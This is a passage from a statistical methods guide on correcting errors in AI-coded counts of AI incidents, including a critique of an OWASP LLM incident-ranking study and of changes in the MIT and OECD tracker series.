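The correction fails when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose that a year later there are 200 thefts among 1,000 incidents, and the model recognises each kind of case as accurately as before. It finds 180 of the thefts and wrongly adds 116 other incidents, for a total of 296. Multiplying by 10/22 gives about 134. Thefts have doubled, but the corrected count has risen by only a third. The uncorrected count has also risen by a third, because multiplying every year's count by the same number doesn't change the trend.

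Precision changed because thefts became more common. A better method uses two rates that depend less on the mix: recall ($r$), and the share of other incidents that the model wrongly labels as theft ($f$, here 13 out of 90, or 14.4%). If the model labels $L$ of $N$ incidents as theft, the estimated number of thefts is:

$$\frac{L - fN}{r - f} = \frac{296 - 144}{0.9 - 0.144} \approx 200$$

Meertens and colleagues found that, of the two approaches, a precision-based correction has the smaller average error when the human-labelled sample comes from the same period as the count. If the mix of categories has shifted since then, that correction is biased, and a larger sample doesn't help. It misses at least 36% of the change in a category's share if the model gets at most 90% of each category right. The second formula is therefore the better choice for a team that can't label a new sample every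 year.

The second formula gives very uncertain answers if $r$ and $f$ are close together. It also assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, but they might change if thieves switch from hijacking accounts to cloning voices.

### Correcting 6,639 security incidents

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* probably makes the most ambitious correction of machine-coded incident counts so far. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. Two members of its working group tested whether practitioners' votes on the 2026 list matched recorded incidents. They labelled 6,639 incidents by having three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) vote on which of 20 categories each belonged to. A human reviewer then settled the labels of 1,200 incidents to make a gold set, or answer key.

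Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical codes that AI systems use to search text. One pair of categories the models confused was prompt injection, which is a mechanism, and "hidden context exposure", an outcome in which someone has revealed the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. Many incidents involve both, and only 31% of those labelled as exposure belonged there. The models may have chosen the outcome where the reviewer chose the mechanism, but the paper doesn't report how many errors went each way.

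The categories for misinformation, weaponised abuse of AI, and attacks that get past safety filters through images, video or audio also overlap. A deepfake video spreading political lies fits all three. No statistical correction can fix this, because the reviewer also had to pick one category.

To turn the labels into a ranking, the researchers used a measurement-error model, which treats each count as an imperfect reading of the true rate. In effect, it works like this:

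1. Take the number of incidents that the models put in a category.
2. Pick a precision and a recall that are plausible given the human checks. One category had a single precision check, so its precision could be anywhere from 3% to 78%.
3. Work out what true rate of incidents would produce that count, allowing for random variation.
4. Repeat this 16,000 times, rank the categories each time, and report the middle rank and the range that contains 90% of the ranks.

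(The paper describes categories with low precision as getting large upward corrections, which is confusing. Low precision should lower a count, and low recall should raise it.)

Many of the resulting ranges are very wide. Prompt injection ranked first in the expert vote but 12th by incidents, with a range from 4th to 18th. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

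To test whether a different classifier would change the ranking, the researchers also compared four other models with the original classifier on balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The original scored 0.863 and the others between 0.69 and 0.74. Three of the four models had also voted, so this wasn't a test of newer AI. The original classifier's ranking of categories correlated at 0.918 with the gold set's, which suggests that the order can be roughly right even when the counts are not.

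The original classifier never answered "out of scope", although about 38% of the gold set belonged there. Dividing by recall can't fix this serious fault because both the count and the recall are zero. One of the other models found 49% of these cases. The paper is also inconsistent about the classifier, since it reports elsewhere that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope.

One of the paper's two authors labeled the gold set alone. This reviewer's blind labels differed from the models' consensus in about 900 cases (75%). After seeing the models' votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus in only 553 of them. In some of the other 350 or so, the reviewer was probably correcting a mistake, but people also tend to accept suggestions, so the precision figures may be too high.

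The researchers never measured precision on news-style incidents, which is the biggest problem for anyone who works with ordinary incident databases. Only 342 of the 6,639 incidents are news-style, all from AIAAIC. The rest come from software vulnerability databases and read like engineering notes. For the news-style incidents, the measurement-error model initially treats every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and for 16 of the 20 categories it initially assumes a recall of about 1%. At 50% precision and 1% recall, the simple formula would turn a count of ten news incidents into 500, and nobody has checked whether either rate is right.

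This affects the study's most striking result, that misinformation ranked second by incidents but 13th in the expert vote. The paper acknowledges that the incident ranking depends on the news-style cases. The 93% for prompt injection is similarly weak evidence of how well the same models would code the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. When the researchers used the models to classify 46 incidents from a separately curated collection, the models reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

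### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A simpler approach doesn't need precision or recall. People label a random sample, someone works out how far off the model's percentage was in that sample, and that difference comes off the model's percentage for everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for a simple proportion:

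$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the model gives an incident the label and 0 if not, and $Y$ is the same for the human. The first term is the model's share among the $N$ incidents that only the model labelled. The second is its average overcount among the $n$ incidents that both labelled. For theft, this gives 0.22 − (0.22 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. The 95% confidence interval is:

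$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N}}$$

$\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\hat{\sigma}^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it requires that the human-labelled incidents come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody has used them to train the model or revise the prompt.

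The table applies this to the constructed data, with 100 incidents that both coders labelled and 1,000 that only the model labelled.

| Method | Theft | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 22% | 38% |
| 100 human labels alone | 10% ± 5.9 points | 40% ± 9.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 7.4 points | 40% ± 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 10% ± 5.0 points | 40% ± 5.3 points |

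The machine labels cut the margin of error for malfunction by about 40%, but they make the margin for theft wider than if the team had ignored the model, because the model's theft labels are so poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning factor, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much weight the machine labels get. The best value in the theft example is about 0.36.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human's. In the constructed data, $R^2$ is about 0.30 for theft and 0.77 for malfunction. With a large enough pool of machine labels, about 70 human labels for theft would therefore give the same precision as 100 without machine labels, and about 24 would be enough for malfunction. Machine labels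 are unlikely to save much human work on the hard categories.

Design-based supervised learning, a method that Egami and colleagues propose, lets a team check a larger share of some kinds of incident than of others. Each incident needs a known chance of selection above zero, and the team weights each error the expert finds by one over that chance. Suppose the expert reads half of the 220 incidents that the model labelled theft and a tenth of the other 780. Of the 110 read from those labelled theft, 65 are not thefts, and each counts twice. Of the 78 read from the rest, one is a theft that the model missed, and it counts ten times. The estimated number of thefts is 220 − 130 + 10 = 100.

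The margin of error is roughly 23 thefts either way. If the expert had ignored the model and read 188 incidents chosen purely at random, the margin would have been about 39. But the estimate depends heavily on the one missed theft the expert found. If the expert had found two, the estimate would have been 110.

The method also suits review plans like the one described earlier, in which the expert reads every incident in a rare category but only a sample of the others. With the right weights, the extra readings can count toward the estimate. Egami and colleagues designed the method mainly for regressions, such as one testing whether chatbot incidents are more likely than others to involve children, after accounting for country and year. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages for such corrections.

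Both methods treat the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026) relax this assumption in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert settles the label for a random part of it. The expert can review more of the cases where the coders disagree, as long as cases where they agree also have some known chance of selection. In experiments, this design reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the coders' labels were informative.

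Correcting for a model's labelling errors can make real effects harder to detect, though. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Without correction, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the intended rate, but raised the share of real effects that the tests missed by up to 60 percentage points. Today's models are better, so the 31% figure is probably out of date. The trade-off remains, because a correction can't supply information that a small human-labelled sample doesn't contain.

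### When a trend comes from the coding

Switching models can create a false trend in the counts. Suppose a database's maintainers use the model from the constructed table to code one year's 1,000 incidents, and it labels 220 as theft. The next year they switch to a better model, which labels 100 of 1,000 incidents as theft. Theft appears to have fallen by more than half, even though the actual mix of incidents was the same in both years. Changing the prompt or a definition can have the same effect.

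Some older incidents in MIT's tracker may have been relabeled in this way. An older, undated page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, put 35% of incidents at the EU AI Act's "high risk" level and 3% at "unacceptable". Its current *Incident overview* puts 26% and 5% at those levels. MIT doesn't explain the difference. The older page also gives 426 incidents as 35% of the total, so the collection then held about 1,200 incidents, of which about 425 were high risk. The tracker now covers 1,600, and 26% of that is 416. The number of high-risk incidents therefore seems to have fallen slightly while the collection grew by almost 400. Unless almost none of the new incidents were high risk, some of the old ones must have changed labels.

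When its method changes, a database is right to relabel old incidents, as long as it relabels all of them. The AI Incident Tracker (2025) did so in June 2025, when its developer revised the pipeline and replaced its 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale. But figures published before and after such a change aren't comparable, so anyone citing the tracker should use a whole series published on one date.

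The OECD switched its monitor to language models in November 2024, which left a break in the series. If its relabelling of older entries covers only events the old method had accepted, it will remove false alarms from the earlier years but won't recover incidents the old method rejected. The earlier totals would then be too low, and the rise since 2024 would look steeper than it was. Until the OECD finishes relabelling and explains which entries it covered, it is safer to start any trend after November 2024.

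If recoding everything is too expensive, a team can run the old and new models on the same random sample from each year and publish the difference. This is only possible while the old model is still available, so it is best done before switching.

Using one model throughout doesn't remove every false trend. In the constructed table, the model labels 24% of misuse cases as theft. If misuse rises from 500 incidents to 700, malfunctions fall from 400 to 200 and thefts stay at 100, the model's theft count will rise from 220 to 263, or about 20%. The two-rate formula doesn't correct this because it combines misuse and malfunction. A team would need to estimate a separate error rate for each pair of categories.

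The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. It calls such patterns indicative. The direction is probably right if the same version of the pipeline coded the incidents from every year, because its error rate would have to change a lot to reverse a steady rise. The size of the change is much less certain.

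Even when incidents are coded correctly, a trend in their number isn't a trend in risk because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, raw counts depend on how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Constant biases cancel out in a comparison between two years, but only if the method of measurement stays constant too. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on those subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third.

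### What a published count should state

A reader can't judge a machine-coded count without knowing how the team produced it. The most useful details are:

- what the number counts (incidents or reports, and primary labels or all labels), and whether the team removed duplicates and composite narratives
- the date of the data, the exact model version, and the prompt and codebook, with a note of any change during the series
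- the model's raw count next to the corrected one, with a confidence interval
- the precision and recall for that category, measured on the same kind of report
- how many incidents people labelled, how the team chose them, whether the coders saw the model's answers first, and how well the coders agreed with each other
- how many incidents the model marked "unclear", since dropping them quietly changes every percentage
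- how many models and prompts the team tried before choosing one

The last item matters because Baumann and colleagues found that they could make 94% of nonexistent effects look statistically significant by picking among their models and a few rewordings of the prompt. They recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tested.

Most of this can go in a methods note, but the interval and the uncorrected figure belong next to the estimate. For the constructed data, a fair statement would be: "About 10% of incidents were thefts (95% interval 5% to 15%). The model's uncorrected figure was 22%. One version of the model coded every incident, and one person labelled a random 100 without seeing the model's answers."
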